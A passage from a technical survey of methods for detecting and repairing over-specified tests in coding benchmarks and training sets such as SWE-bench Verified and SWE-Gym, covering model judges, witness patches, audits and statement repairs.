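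Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score every task, and the lower score counts. The screen therefore flags a task only if both give it at least a 3. Under OpenAI's 2024 rule, by contrast, one objection was enough to flag a task. If the two scores differ by two or more points, Aggarwal and Hu also mark the task as uncertain.

Running both judges on 1,343 tasks cost $94, or about 7 cents per task. At that price, 30,000 tasks would cost about $2,100, compared with about $3 million for human review.

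### How accurate the judges are

To measure accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu needed tasks whose answer was already known. They used three groups:

- 112 tasks that OpenAI left out of SWE-bench Verified, where all three annotators thought the tests might reject valid fixes but found the issue clear;
- 75 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, in their original form, whose narrow tests other researchers later repaired;
- 157 Verified tasks that should be fine, because all three annotators accepted the tests and at least 90% of the top 30 agents solved them, with patches that differed from one another.

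They developed the prompt on 138 of these tasks, froze it, and ran it once on the other 206. The table shows the results on those 206.

| Who must flag the task | Over-specified tasks flagged | Those from SWE-bench | Those from Pro | Fine tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 100 of 112 (89%) | 65 of 67 (97%) | 35 of 45 (78%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
| Claude alone | 100 of 112 (89%) | 65 of 67 (97%) | 35 of 45 (78%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
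| GPT alone | 105 of 112 (94%) | 65 of 67 (97%) | 40 of 45 (89%) | 17 of 94 (18%) |

Requiring both models to agree removes most of GPT's false flags, but Claude alone does exactly as well as the pair, so a builder could halve the number of calls by using only Claude. The second model protects against a judge that flags too many tasks, a problem that is hard to recognise without labelled tasks.

The judges miss more on Pro, where the statements are longer and already give many names, signatures and messages. The demands that the statements leave out are probably harder to notice. A training set with detailed, model-written statements may resemble Pro more than SWE-bench in this respect, so 78% is the safer figure for planning.

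The four false flags are for tests that require a particular order in a de-duplicated list, an exact error message, a particular array shape and a particular internal collection. Nearly every top agent makes the required choice, but a reasonable developer might not. Some of these flags may therefore be correct answers to the question the judges were asked, in which case the labels are wrong.

Other evidence also suggests that the human labels contain such errors. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), from researchers at Zhejiang University, started with 981 SWE-bench tasks on which OpenAI's three annotators agreed about the tests. Two of the researchers looked for tests that the annotators had accepted even though they require an exact error message missing from the issue, and removed 148 tasks.

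### Changing the prompt

Aggarwal and Hu tried variations on the 138 development tasks.

| Prompt | Over-specified tasks flagged | Fine tasks wrongly flagged | Flags that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 61 of 75 (81%) | 2 of 63 (3%) | |
| The same prompt again | 60 of 75 (80%) | 3 of 63 (5%) | 6 |
| With the gold patch | 65 of 75 (87%) | 3 of 63 (5%) | 5 |
| One paragraph | 54 of 75 (72%) | 4 of 63 (6%) | 9 |

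Giving the judges the gold patch changed no more flags than rerunning them did. The two models agreed more often with the patch, which cut the number of uncertain tasks from 10 to 5. There is therefore little evidence here that the patch anchors the judges or that it greatly improves recall. Including it still seems reasonable, because the Qwen team's judge found more aligned tasks with the gold patch and a builder always has one.

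The one-paragraph prompt names the defect and the four scores but doesn't define the scores. Most of the loss came from Pro, where the judges found 16 of 30 over-specified tasks instead of 22.

### From flags to a rate

The two judges flagged 117 Verified tasks (23%), 78 with a score of 3 and 39 with a score of 4. They also flagged 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%), or 31% excluding the 75 tasks already known to be over-specified.

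Dropping every task that the judges flag can make a training set easier. In Verified, they flagged 13% of the tasks that OpenAI's annotators expected to take under 15 minutes, 25% of those expected to take 15 minutes to an hour, and 58% of the longer ones.

The flag rate isn't quite the share of over-specified tasks, because the judges miss some and wrongly flag others. Let p be the true share, s the share of over-specified tasks that the judges flag, and q the share of fine tasks that they flag. The flag rate f is then

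f = p × s + (1 − p) × q,

which gives

p = (f − q) / (s − q).

With f = 117/500, s = 100/112 and q = 4/94, p is 22.5%, so about 113 of the 500 tasks would be over-specified. The judges would have caught 101 of them, missed 12, and wrongly flagged 16 fine tasks. These errors nearly cancel out, so the estimate is close to the 23.4% of tasks that the judges flagged. Setting s to the recall on SWE-bench tasks alone, 97%, lowers the estimate to 21%.

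This looks more precise than it is, because s and q come from clear cases. All three annotators had objected to the bad SWE-bench tasks, and nearly every top agent had solved the good ones. The 157 good tasks are part of Verified, and the judges flagged six of them. The other 111 flags fall on the remaining 343 tasks, for which Aggarwal and Hu have no such labels. The two models agreed on 91% of the held-out tasks but on only 83% of Verified, where 87 tasks were flagged by only one of them.

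The next table shows what the same 117 flags would mean under other error rates. Only the first row uses measured ones.

| Over-specified tasks flagged | Fine tasks wrongly flagged | Implied share over-specified |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 4% | 23% |
| 60% | 4% | 35% |
| 89% | 15% | 11% |
| 60% | 15% | 19% |

For Pro the correction is even less certain, because there were no tasks known to be fine on which to test the judges. Assuming a recall of 78% and the same false-flag rate as on Verified, the true share would be 42%. OpenAI's July reviewers found problems that could cause false negatives in only about a quarter of Pro, although they didn't review the tasks that an automatic filter had passed. The judges may well raise more false alarms on Pro than on Verified.

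Recall matters even more when the training set has not been screened. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of tasks in SWE-Gym were over-specified. If the same share of a 10,000-task set were over-specified and the judges made errors at the rates measured in validation, dropping the flagged tasks would leave about 4,900, of which 12% would be over-specified. If the judges caught only 60% of the over-specified tasks, about 6,500 tasks would remain, and a third of them would be over-specified.

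### SPICE

Oliva and colleagues built SPICE, an earlier and cheaper screen, after their exhausting manual review. SPICE uses models to reproduce the ratings from OpenAI's 2024 screening. To rate the tests, a model uses Aider, an open-source coding assistant that supplies a summary of the repository's classes and functions. The model also reads the files that the gold patch and the test changes touch. If it finds any fault with the tests, it has to give a counter-example, such as a valid patch that they would reject. The rating is decided by a vote across three runs.

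Oliva and colleagues compared SPICE's labels with the majority label from OpenAI's annotators on 110 tasks. With the best model for each question, SPICE matched the majority 87.3% of the time when judging whether the issue was clear, but only 68.5% of the time when judging the tests. GPT-4o mini, the best model for judging issues, matched the majority on the tests 41.8% of the time. Reviewers who checked 48 of SPICE's results agreed with 60% of its test labels.

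The annotators' labels are part of the problem, since even a good judge can't match annotators who often disagreed with one another. SPICE's labels also don't distinguish narrow tests from broad ones, because the scale doesn't.

SPICE also tends to be too strict, marking simple but valid tests as inadequate. In a collection of 6,802 tasks from SWE-Gym's repositories, it accepted the tests for only 49.2%. Discarding the rest would probably remove many good tasks.

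Disagreement among the three runs is still a useful warning that a label may be wrong. The runs agreed no better than chance on labels the reviewers rejected, compared with a Krippendorff's α of 0.45 on labels they accepted. SPICE costs $5.10 per 1,000 tasks, so a builder can afford to run it on every task and have people review the split votes.

Newer models help in some cases but not all. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reran SPICE and compared it with a new screen called ExLabel, which collects lessons from human-labelled tasks and gives the model the three most relevant ones. The comparison also includes Codex and Claude Code, coding agents that can explore the repository. All results below use GPT-5.6 Luna. F1 is high only if a screen finds most inadequate tests and most of its flags are correct.

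| Screen | F1, Python | Good tasks lost, Python | F1, seven other languages | Good tasks lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no guidance | 12.7 | 2.8% | 20.3 | 3.2% |
| Claude Code | 30.6 | 4.6% | 35.2 | 9.4% |
| Codex | 43.6 | 4.6% | 38.9 | 8.7% |
| SPICE | 75.8 | 23.9% | 35.7 | 47.6% |
| ExLabel | 79.4 | 21.1% | 40.0 | 30.1% |

A language-model judge with no guidance accepts almost every test. Telling the judge what to look for helps more than giving it access to the repository. Even the best screen is weak outside Python, which is a serious limitation for a collection like SWE-rebench V2, which covers 20 languages.

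ExLabel kept 1,724 of 5,000 SWE-rebench tasks, and this filtering improved the score of a small model trained on successful attempts. The model solved 66.2% of Verified when trained on attempts at the kept tasks, compared with 54.4% when trained on attempts from all 5,000. But both versions learned only from attempts that had passed the tests, as in the R2E-Gym comparison, so the result can't show what reinforcement learning would gain from removing false negatives.

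### PAIChecker

Wang and colleagues instead compare the pull request with the issue. Their tool, PAIChecker, looks for five kinds of mismatch. Three were described earlier: scope creep, incomplete specification and unspecified literals. The other two are defective pull requests, where the merged fix was incomplete or introduced a bug, and follow-up pull requests, which finish or correct an earlier fix already in the repository.

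Wang and colleagues read all 500 Verified tasks by hand and found at least one mismatch in 68 (13.6%). This isn't an estimate of false negatives, because the largest group is the 30 tasks with defective pull requests, whose tests may demand buggy behaviour but may also check too little. Scope creep, incomplete specification and unspecified literals together cover at most 41 tasks, or 8%. That is far below Aggarwal and Hu's 23%, partly because PAIChecker has no category for new names or private helpers.

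In SWE-Gym, the two annotators found a mismatch in 1,080 of the 2,438 tasks (44.3%). They agreed closely on whether a task had any mismatch, with a Cohen's κ of 0.91. (Like α, κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.) Agreement on test ratings in Oliva and colleagues' study of the same kind of tasks never exceeded 0.39. Much of the difference is probably because annotators can look up whether a pull request closes three issues, while engineers can easily disagree about which solutions are reasonable. The stricter definitions also leave out many of the false negatives that Zhang and colleagues found.

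To automate the labelling, PAIChecker splits the work among several agents:

1. One agent reads the issue and its discussion for details that someone added or changed later.
2. Another compares the issue with what the pull request claims to do, and looks for hard-coded values in the tests.
3. A third searches GitHub for earlier and later pull requests about the same problem.
4. A coordinator drops labels that the evidence doesn't support, and can mark a mismatch that fits none of the five patterns.
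5. A final agent checks the remaining labels against the code and removes any that don't hold up.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, PAIChecker agreed with the human verdict on whether there was a mismatch for 92% of SWE-Gym tasks. It was especially good at detecting unspecified literals, with an F1 of 89.6. Performance depends heavily on the model. With Qwen-3.5 Plus, the F1 for unspecified literals fell to 52.4, and the tool found only 63% of the mismatched tasks. PAIChecker costs between 8 and 23 cents per task, slightly more than Aggarwal and Hu's two judges.

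PAIChecker and SPICE flag largely different tasks. Of the 644 tasks that both examined, SPICE flagged 143 and PAIChecker flagged 281, with 78 in common. About 62 would overlap if the flags were unrelated. Only PAIChecker flags dask-7305, because the merged fix broke something else. Wang and colleagues say the difference in dask-6862, which only SPICE flags, is just the name of an interface and the requested behaviour is intact, but a test that calls an unstated name could still reject a correct patch.

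A builder can use the two approaches together. PAIChecker's first two agents find requirements in the pull request's history that a judge examining the tests may not recognise as missing from the issue. Aggarwal and Hu's judges find the names and private helpers that PAIChecker doesn't look for.

### What reading cannot settle

A judge that doesn't see the repository may flag a detail as unspecified even though existing code determines it. In one of the examples of a labelling error in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, a Django issue reports that subcommands no longer format their error messages properly, and the test requires the line "manage.py subparser foo: error: argument bar: invalid int value: 'twelve'". The paper counts the test as too strict because the issue doesn't include that wording. But Python's standard argument parser produces it, so a developer who restores the formatting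 in the usual way gets the right message without guessing.

A judge with access to the repository may still draw the wrong conclusion from what it finds. The issue in django-15869 is a request to deprecate the `length_is` template filter, and the test requires the exact text of the warning. Codex and Claude Code found that other Django tests also check deprecation messages word for word, and concluded that the test was fair. But that convention would make this test fair only if a solver could also use it to work out what the new message should say.

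A judge can also flag the right task for the wrong reason. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tested models on defects that benchmark maintainers had already acknowledged. Counting any flag as a success gave recall up to 54 percentage points higher than requiring the model to identify the actual defect. Under the stricter rule, GPT-5.4 found between 35% and 60% of the defects. Aggarwal and Hu's 89% figure counts any flag. That measure is good enough for dropping tasks, but a builder who wants to repair a test needs to know that the judge has found the right line.

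Models' attempts at a task provide evidence that the task files don't. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to audit several benchmarks twice, first from the task files and then with recorded attempts and test output as well. On average, the first audit caught only 53% of the major problems found in the second. Some of the problems it missed were faults in the computing environment, which are hard to see without running anything. People checked 25 major findings from the second kind of audit on SWE-bench Verified and fully confirmed 23.

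Even when given the attempted patch, a judge may be unable to determine whether it is correct. The test in astropy-13033, for example, requires one particular sentence about missing columns. A judge can predict that an exception with different wording will fail, but the same patch may also check the wrong columns, and the test would fail either way. To find out whether the wording alone caused the failure, someone has to run a patch that gets everything else right.

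## Confirming a suspected error by running another fix

Aggarwal and Hu point out that a false negative is harder to demonstrate than a false positive. A plainly wrong patch that passes the hidden tests proves that the tests are too weak, but a patch that fails them may be correct or broken.

A witness patch helps to check whether a suspected error is real. It is a reasonable alternative fix that differs from the gold patch in the suspicious detail, such as the wording of astropy-13033's exception, but otherwise does the same job. If the gold patch passes the tests and the witness patch fails, that detail is almost certainly the cause.

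A convincing witness meets four conditions:

- It fixes the reported problem when someone runs the example from the issue.
- It passes the pass-to-pass tests and any fail-to-pass tests that nobody suspects.
- It fails at the suspicious line, not because of a typo or a crash somewhere else.
- A competent developer could have written it from the task statement and the repository.

Running the code can settle the first three, provided the issue contains an example to run. The last one is a matter of judgment.

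### Rating every assertion in SWE-Gym

Zhang and colleagues used witness patches to audit SWE-Gym in October 2026. In November they released the 1,087 remaining tasks, some with repaired statements, as SWE-Gym-Verified.

Two "families" judged the tasks, each pairing a language model with a coding agent that can run commands. One was Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code, and the other was GPT-6.1 Sol with Codex CLI. The audit began with 2,265 tasks and dropped those with flaky tests, empty statements and similar defects, which left 2,001 to judge. It also dropped tasks whose statement both families found misleading in light of the tests, so some direct contradictions between statement and test were not counted.

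For each remaining task, the procedure was as follows.

1. Both models read every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. An assertion is a single check, such as a comparison of two values or a call that must raise an error.
2. Each model scores the task: 0 if no assertion can reject a correct patch, 1 if it is unsure, and 2 or more if it can name a reasonable patch that an assertion would reject.
3. If both models give a 0, the audit clears the task without running anything.
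4. If both give at least a 2, each family's agent writes its own witness patch and runs the tests on it.
5. For any other combination, the agents also write and run witnesses. Each family then reviews the other's witness, and the two debate once.
6. The task gets a false-negative verdict if the tests reject a witness and at least one family maintains that the witness is reasonable.

The models receive the statement, the tests, the gold patch (labelled as one possible solution) and repository code selected by a script. The script includes the code that the gold patch edits, similar code elsewhere, and whether each name that the issue doesn't mention already exists in the repository. This gives the models a better chance than Aggarwal and Hu's judges had of detecting that existing code determines a detail. The models don't receive the task's pass rate, so a low one can't bias their judgments.

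One audited task, moto-4846, comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that developers can test against it. The issue reports that moto raises no error when a user removes a permission that doesn't exist, whereas the real service raises `ResourceNotFoundException`. The test also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource." Each family's witness raised the right exception with a different message, so both failed the test. A developer might find Amazon's wording by trying the real service, but the issue doesn't include it.

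Apart from the flagged assertions, most witnesses in the audit behaved like the gold patch. Of the executed witnesses, 98.3% passed every pass-to-pass test, and 92.1% also passed every fail-to-pass test that contained no flagged assertion. When one of the remaining 7.9% fails a flagged assertion, that is weaker evidence of an error in the test, because the patch itself may be faulty.

### What the audit found

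The audit gave a false-negative verdict to 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks, or 55%. Both families confirmed 963 of these verdicts, which cover 48% of all tasks. The other 128 are contested because only one family upheld them.

| Evidence for the verdict | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both families' witnesses fail the same test, with no mutual review | 810 |
| Both families confirm after review and debate | 85 |
| Both families confirm, but on other evidence | 68 |
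| Only one family upholds the verdict | 128 |
| Total | 1,091 |

Of the 374 tasks that went to mutual review and debate, the families cleared 171, or 46%. In most of the confirmed cases, however, each family judged only its own witness, so review might have overturned some of those verdicts too. These cases were clearer to begin with, because both models had independently described a reasonable patch that the tests would reject. In 810 of them, the two witnesses then failed the same test.

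### How reliable the verdicts are

The two models agreed closely on which tasks had a suspicious assertion, with a Cohen's κ of 0.80. But models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues also had people check a sample.

Two members of the team labelled 75 assertions without AI help and without knowing the audit's verdicts. They decided whether the statement or the repository determines what each assertion checks or leaves it open. Both called 33 of the 45 flagged assertions open (73%). The other 30 came from tasks that the audit had kept, and were the ones that a small model's patches failed most often. One annotator called three of these open and the other called one.

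If only 73% of the 1,091 verdicts were right, 40% of the judged tasks would still have an unfair test. The real figure is probably higher. In the sample of 45 flagged assertions, the annotators upheld 25 of the 37 from tasks that the small model sometimes solves and all eight from tasks that it never solves. Tasks that it never solves make up a much larger share of the verdicts than of this sample. However, the annotators belonged to the research team, and they judged whether a detail was open, not whether a particular witness was a good fix.

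The audit also used witnesses and debate on 79 randomly chosen cleared tasks to look for missed errors. One task received a confirmed verdict and another a contested one. At that rate of two in 79, the audit would have missed about 23 false negatives among the roughly 900 tasks without a verdict. Because the sample is small, the number could be as high as 80, which would raise the 55% to 59%.

The audit cost at least $1.30 per task, not counting the GPT family's agent runs. At that rate, 30,000 tasks would cost at least $39,000, far more than Aggarwal and Hu's judges would cost but a small fraction of the price of human review.

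A builder may not need to run a witness for every task. Claude's rating alone matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's on 95%. These figures somewhat overstate the ratings' accuracy, because two high or two low ratings largely decide the verdict. Still, a builder with a limited budget could run witnesses and debates only on tasks where the models disagree or are unsure, since that is where the extra work most often cleared a suspect test.

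### MONAI-2454, a verdict that stays disputed

MONAI is a medical imaging library, and its `ToTensor()` converts an image into a tensor, the PyTorch library's array type. In the issue behind MONAI-2454, the reporter says that `ToTensor()` adds a dimension to "a numpy array with 0 dims", which holds a single number. The reporter attributes this to the function `np.ascontiguousarray` and gives `np.ascontiguousarray(2)` as an example.

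The fail-to-pass test also calls `ToTensor()` on the ordinary Python integer 5. A patch that makes a special case of zero-dimensional arrays corrects the reported behaviour but fails on the integer. Nobody disputes that result. The families disagree about whether such a patch is a proper fix:

- One holds that the issue reports a problem with arrays, so the test goes beyond it.
- The other holds that the issue names the root cause and demonstrates it on an integer, so a patch that leaves integers wrong hasn't resolved the issue.

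The repository doesn't clearly settle which reading is right. In an earlier version of the code that MONAI publishes with its documentation, `ToTensor()` declares arrays and tensors as its inputs, which favours the narrower reading. But the same code passes anything that isn't a tensor through `np.ascontiguousarray`, so an integer triggers the fault that the reporter identified.

Aggarwal and Hu's definition of a reasonable fix doesn't help much either. It requires a fix to handle closely related inputs as well as the reported one, and the dispute is about whether the integer 5 is closely related to an array containing one number.

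Zhang and colleagues treat a contested verdict like a confirmed one and repair or remove the task. They removed MONAI-2454 after trying to repair it. This is sensible for a training set, where losing a fair task does little harm. Anyone estimating how common false negatives are should report the share with and without the contested cases.

### A probe in both directions

Liu and colleagues checked a much larger pool in *Arctic-SWE*, published in October 2026. They took 21,099 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE and first repeated the admission check, which 17,861 passed. They also recorded which assertions fail on the original code and pass with the gold patch. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, then received each task's gold patch, tests and recorded results, together with a command line. It had to answer three questions in order:

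1. Does the gold patch fix the issue?
2. Do the tests check what the issue asks for?
3. Does the issue state what the tests require?

To check the tests, the agent writes two kinds of patch and scores them. The first kind resolves the issue correctly but differently from the gold patch. If it gets no reward, the agent labels the tests over-restrictive. The second kind is plausible but wrong, such as a shortcut or partial fix that a solver might write from the issue alone. If it gets full reward, the tests are too loose.

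The agent scores both with the same program that computes the reward during reinforcement learning. A separate test script might select different tests or handle crashes differently, so its results might not match the training reward. A zero from the training scorer means that an agent submitting this patch would have received no reward.

Liu and colleagues look for tests that are too loose as well as tests that are too strict, partly because a procedure that looks for only one kind of fault is biased towards finding it. They can also check the results from one kind of patch against those from the other. In amaranth-1317, from a Python toolkit for designing hardware, the issue is a request to rename the class `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`. The agent's wrong patch added a single line that made `EnumType` a second name for the old class, and it passed all 20 fail-to-pass tests. A patch that actually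 renamed the class also passed. The tests were therefore too loose, but the agent had no evidence that they were too strict.

### walinuxagent-951

A task from SWE-rebench V2 shows how the probe finds an over-restrictive test. The task involves WALinuxAgent, a program that runs on Linux machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Someone reported that the help text from `waagent -help` leaves out the `-show-configuration` option.

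The obvious fix is to add the option to the help text. The developers' change, of which the Linux distribution CentOS keeps a copy, also makes the function `usage()` return the text as a string, which the main program then prints. Previously, `usage()` printed the text itself. The new test begins with `message = usage()` and then looks for eleven options in `message`, ending with `-show-configuration`.

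Liu and colleagues' agent added the missing option to the printed text and left `usage()` as a function that prints. It confirmed that `waagent -help` now showed the option, then ran the scorer, which returned a reward of zero.

A Python function without a return statement returns `None`, so `message` contains no text to search. The test in CentOS's copy would crash at its first check, for the option `-verbose`, even though that option had been in the help text all along. It would crash the same way on the original code. The test therefore qualifies as fail-to-pass because of what `usage()` returns, and would have qualified even if the help text had been complete.

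A solver has no reason to guess the change, because the main program in the original code calls `usage()` and the neighbouring `version()` the same way, without using any return value.

### How often the probe found over-restrictive tests

The agent called the tests over-restrictive in 3,143 of the 17,861 tasks (17.6%). In another 1,233 tasks, it found the tests acceptable but rewrote the issue to add a missing requirement. The rates vary a good deal between the three collections.

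| Collection | Tasks judged | Over-restrictive tests | Issue rewritten | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 3,515 | 282 (8%) | 330 (9%) | 17% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 5,308 | 1,227 (23%) | 473 (9%) | 32% |
| Scale-SWE | 9,038 | 1,634 (18%) | 430 (5%) | 23% |
| All | 17,861 | 3,143 (17.6%) | 1,233 (7%) | 24.5% |

The differences mostly fit how each collection was built. The two with model-written statements have lower totals than SWE-rebench V2, whose main collection uses original issues. But R2E-Gym's statements omit a requirement about as often as SWE-rebench V2's issues do. R2E-Gym's total is lower because it has fewer tests that require a particular implementation.

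The SWE-rebench V2 figures apply only to the Python tasks that Liu and colleagues selected, not to the other languages in that collection.

### Why 55% and 17.6% are not comparable

These two audits differ in at least four ways, so their results, one about three times the other, are not measurements of the same thing.

The two studies judged different tasks. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-Gym, which contains the original issues and was not screened for unfair tests. Liu and colleagues used three other collections, two of which have model-written statements. Their results range from 8% to 23% across the three, so the choice of collection matters a lot. SWE-rebench V2 is the most similar of these to SWE-Gym, but its builders had already removed tasks with unclear issues.

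The audits also assess different units. Zhang and colleagues rate each assertion and aim a witness at the suspicious detail, and one bad assertion is enough for a verdict. Liu and colleagues use an agent that judges the tests as a whole and chooses which alternative fixes to try. Suppose one of a task's ten assertions requires a particular sort order. An agent that tries two alternative fixes might use that order both times and conclude that the tests are fair, whereas a witness aimed at the sort order would expose the problem.

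Liu and colleagues' procedure stops at the first fault, so it rejected 926 tasks because of the gold patch before any fault in their tests could count. It also gives each task only one label, even if the tests are both too loose and over-restrictive. The largest group, with 5,351 tasks, has tests that are too loose, and some of those tests may also reject correct fixes.

Finally, the 17.6% excludes tasks that a better statement could repair, whereas the 55% includes them. Adding the 1,233 rewritten issues raises Liu and colleagues' figure to 24.5%. Some tasks that the agent rejected for other reasons were also noted as missing a requirement, and including these raises the figure to about 26%. Excluding repairable tasks from Zhang and colleagues' audit instead leaves 471 tasks, or 24% of those judged, which is much closer to 17.6%. The two teams may still differ on which tasks they consider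 repairable.

Wang and colleagues' human labels are a fairer comparison for the 55%, because they cover the same collection. On the 1,875 tasks with both a human label and an audit verdict, the annotators marked 726 (39%) as scope creep, incomplete specification or unspecified literal. The audit found a false negative in about 54% of the same 1,875 tasks. The human labels don't cover new names or private helpers, so their figure should be lower.

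| Audit | Tasks | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-Gym | Tests reject a witness that at least one family finds reasonable | 55% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-Gym | The same, confirmed by both families | 48% |
| Wang and colleagues | SWE-Gym, tasks that both teams labelled | Annotators mark one of three mismatches | 39% |
| Liu and colleagues | Three other training sets | Agent finds the tests over-restrictive | 17.6% |
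| Liu and colleagues | Three other training sets | The same, or agent rewrites the issue | 24.5% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-bench Verified | Two models flag the tests after reading them | 23% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-Bench Pro | Two models flag the tests after reading them | 35% |

A builder who uses original issues without further screening can expect figures closer to SWE-Gym's. For model-written statements, the R2E-Gym and Scale-SWE rates are a better starting point, though they are probably too low because of how the probe works.

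### A model still decides what is reasonable

A judge that only reads the code may wrongly predict that a test will reject a patch. Running the patch against the test rules out this mistake. But in both audits, a language model still decides whether the rejected patch was a reasonable fix.

The models are looking for a patch that fails. An agent told to write a fix that differs from the gold patch in one detail can usually produce one, even if no developer would make that choice. The model families in Zhang and colleagues' study cleared a high share of tasks after review, which suggests that such contrived fixes are a real risk.

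Liu and colleagues' results have less protection against it. One model writes the alternative patch, judges it correct and reports the score, and no second model checks that judgment. Nobody independently re-ran the patches behind the reports. The team trained models on strengthened versions of the tests labelled too loose, which gave some support to those labels, but it didn't do a separate test of this kind for the over-restrictive label.

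Failing to find a witness doesn't prove that the tests are fair, because the agent may not have thought of the alternative that a developer would choose.

Patches that agents wrote while trying to solve the task can help show which choices are reasonable. Nobody asked these agents to differ from the gold patch, so a choice that several of them make is unlikely to be contrived. Aggarwal and Hu re-ran failed patches of this kind to check their flags, keeping only those that failed at least one fail-to-pass test and no pass-to-pass test. This left 2,186 patches, covering 108 of the 117 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the suspicious requirements in the tests without seeing any of the patches.

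The loosened tests accepted 1,331 of the patches (61%), with at least one patch passing on 86 of the 108 tasks. But some patches would have passed any weaker test, so Aggarwal and Hu also had the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 120 of 417 patches (29%) passed.

Most of those 120 patches came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read some of the patches and found that in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered. On the other 74 tasks, only 8% of the patches passed.

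The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flags pick out real problems. It doesn't prove that any particular patch is correct, because the patch may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks.

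## Repairing, loosening or removing a task

Once a builder has confirmed that a test rejects correct patches, they can repair the task statement, loosen the test or remove the task. Repairing the statement means adding the missing requirement and leaving the test unchanged. Loosening the test means changing it to accept the correct patches it rejected.

Repairing the statement shrinks C, the set of correct patches. If the repaired statement specifies an error message, a patch with different wording is now incorrect, and the tests should reject it. However, the added requirement can give away the solution. Loosening the tests enlarges A, the set of patches they accept, but it can cause a wrong patch to be rewarded. Removing the task avoids both problems but leaves fewer tasks, and over-specified tests seem to be most common in the longer ones.

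### Adding the missing requirement

Zhang and colleagues repaired SWE-Gym tasks by adding a short block of requirements to the end of the issue. In moto-4846, the issue asks for a particular exception, but the test also checks the exception's message, so the repair adds one sentence giving that message. Qwen3.5-9B, the small model they planned to train, solved the original task in none of eight attempts and the repaired task in seven.

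They removed 471 tasks instead of repairing them, because no change to the statement could make the test fair. Both model families reached that conclusion for 310 of these. In nearly all the others, the test needs a private name or an internal module, or checks how the code calls a mock. They also removed faulty tasks that the small model always solved, because those weren't useful for training.

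For the remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote requirements that were meant to make every suspicious assertion follow from the statement. Each repair then had to pass several checks:

1. A script confirms that the new text contains no file paths or private names, and that anything it quotes is exact.
2. Both model families match each new requirement to an assertion that the audit had flagged. This keeps out hints that the tests don't make necessary.
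3. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for leaks, meaning text that reveals the solution. One objection is enough to reject the repair.
4. The small model attempts the repaired task. If two or more attempts fail the same assertion in the same way, the model families review and debate one of those patches. They remove the task if both conclude that the test is still unfair.
5. The repaired task goes through the whole audit again.

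Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 (31%) were good enough to keep. Of the rest, 341 failed one of the first four checks or a trial in which Claude attempted the repaired task without seeing the tests, and 32 failed the repeated audit. The model couldn't write a repair for the remaining 31.

The repairs that survived raised the small model's average number of passes by 2.1 out of eight on the 154 tasks it attempted with both versions of the statement. Some of that rise could have been luck, because a task that happens to get few passes the first time will tend to get more the second time. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured 92 unchanged tasks again, and the average on those changed by 0.0. The rise also supports the audit's original verdicts, because supplying the missing detail would have made little difference if its absence hadn't been what held the model back.

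However, the fourth check removed some tasks that the model kept failing, so the average slightly favours successful repairs. An added requirement can also make a task easier in ways unrelated to fairness. The issue in dvc-4005 is about metrics and plots, but the test calls `DvcTree.open` directly, so the repair has to name that function, which also tells the agent where the fix belongs. The number of passes again rose from zero to seven, but the model no longer had to trace the problem from the plots to the function, whereas in moto-4846 it still had to find where to raise the exception.

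### When a rewrite would dictate the implementation

Liu and colleagues' agent rewrote the issue in 1,233 tasks. It had to keep the reporter's voice and any code that reproduces the problem. It also had to describe the expected behavior without explaining how to implement it, and was not allowed to name private helpers or file locations that the gold patch introduced.

One of these tasks, cookiecutter-964, comes from Cookiecutter, a tool that creates new projects from templates. Users can add scripts, called hooks, that run during this process. According to the original issue, if a hook fails while Cookiecutter is overwriting an existing project, the tool deletes files that were there before. But two of the three fail-to-pass tests check a different failure, in which a template uses an undefined variable. The agent fixed only the hook failure, so it passed one test and received no reward.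 Under the rewritten issue, Cookiecutter must preserve existing files whenever it stops after starting on the project directory. This covers both failures, and the solver still has to find the code responsible.

Adding one sentence to the issue could also have repaired walinuxagent-951, whose test requires `usage()` to return the help text rather than print it. Liu and colleagues removed the task instead, because they thought the addition would change the job from fixing a bug to reproducing the developers' implementation and would keep a defective test in the reward. Their agent therefore checks whether the tests are too restrictive before it checks whether the issue is incomplete. In the opposite order, it could make every unfair test look fair by writing the test's requirements into the issue.

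The line between behaviour and implementation isn't always clear. Zhang and colleagues kept the task dvc-4005 by naming a function that the user never mentioned, but Liu and colleagues' rule might well have removed the task. A builder has to choose a rule and apply it consistently. The stricter rule makes sense if the agent is supposed to learn to find faults as well as fix them.

Liu and colleagues rejected only two of 1,235 rewrites, both for leaving out parts of the original issue. But the agent had already removed the tasks that were hardest to repair, and no second model checked the rewrites for leaks, so the low rejection rate doesn't show that these rewrites were better than Zhang and colleagues' repairs.

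### Requirements and interface lists in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro's human-written requirements and interface lists were meant to prevent false negatives from the start. According to Scale Labs, the requirements are based on the tests, so if a test checks for an exact log message, a requirement gives that message. The interface list covers the public functions and classes that the gold patch adds or changes, with their locations, inputs and outputs.

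In one task, the solver must make Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, use Google Books when its other sources have no data on a book. One requirement is to log a warning and skip the book if Google returns several matches. The interface list has eight entries, including `fetch_google_book` and `process_google_book`. The solver no longer has to guess these names, but also receives a good part of the developers' design.

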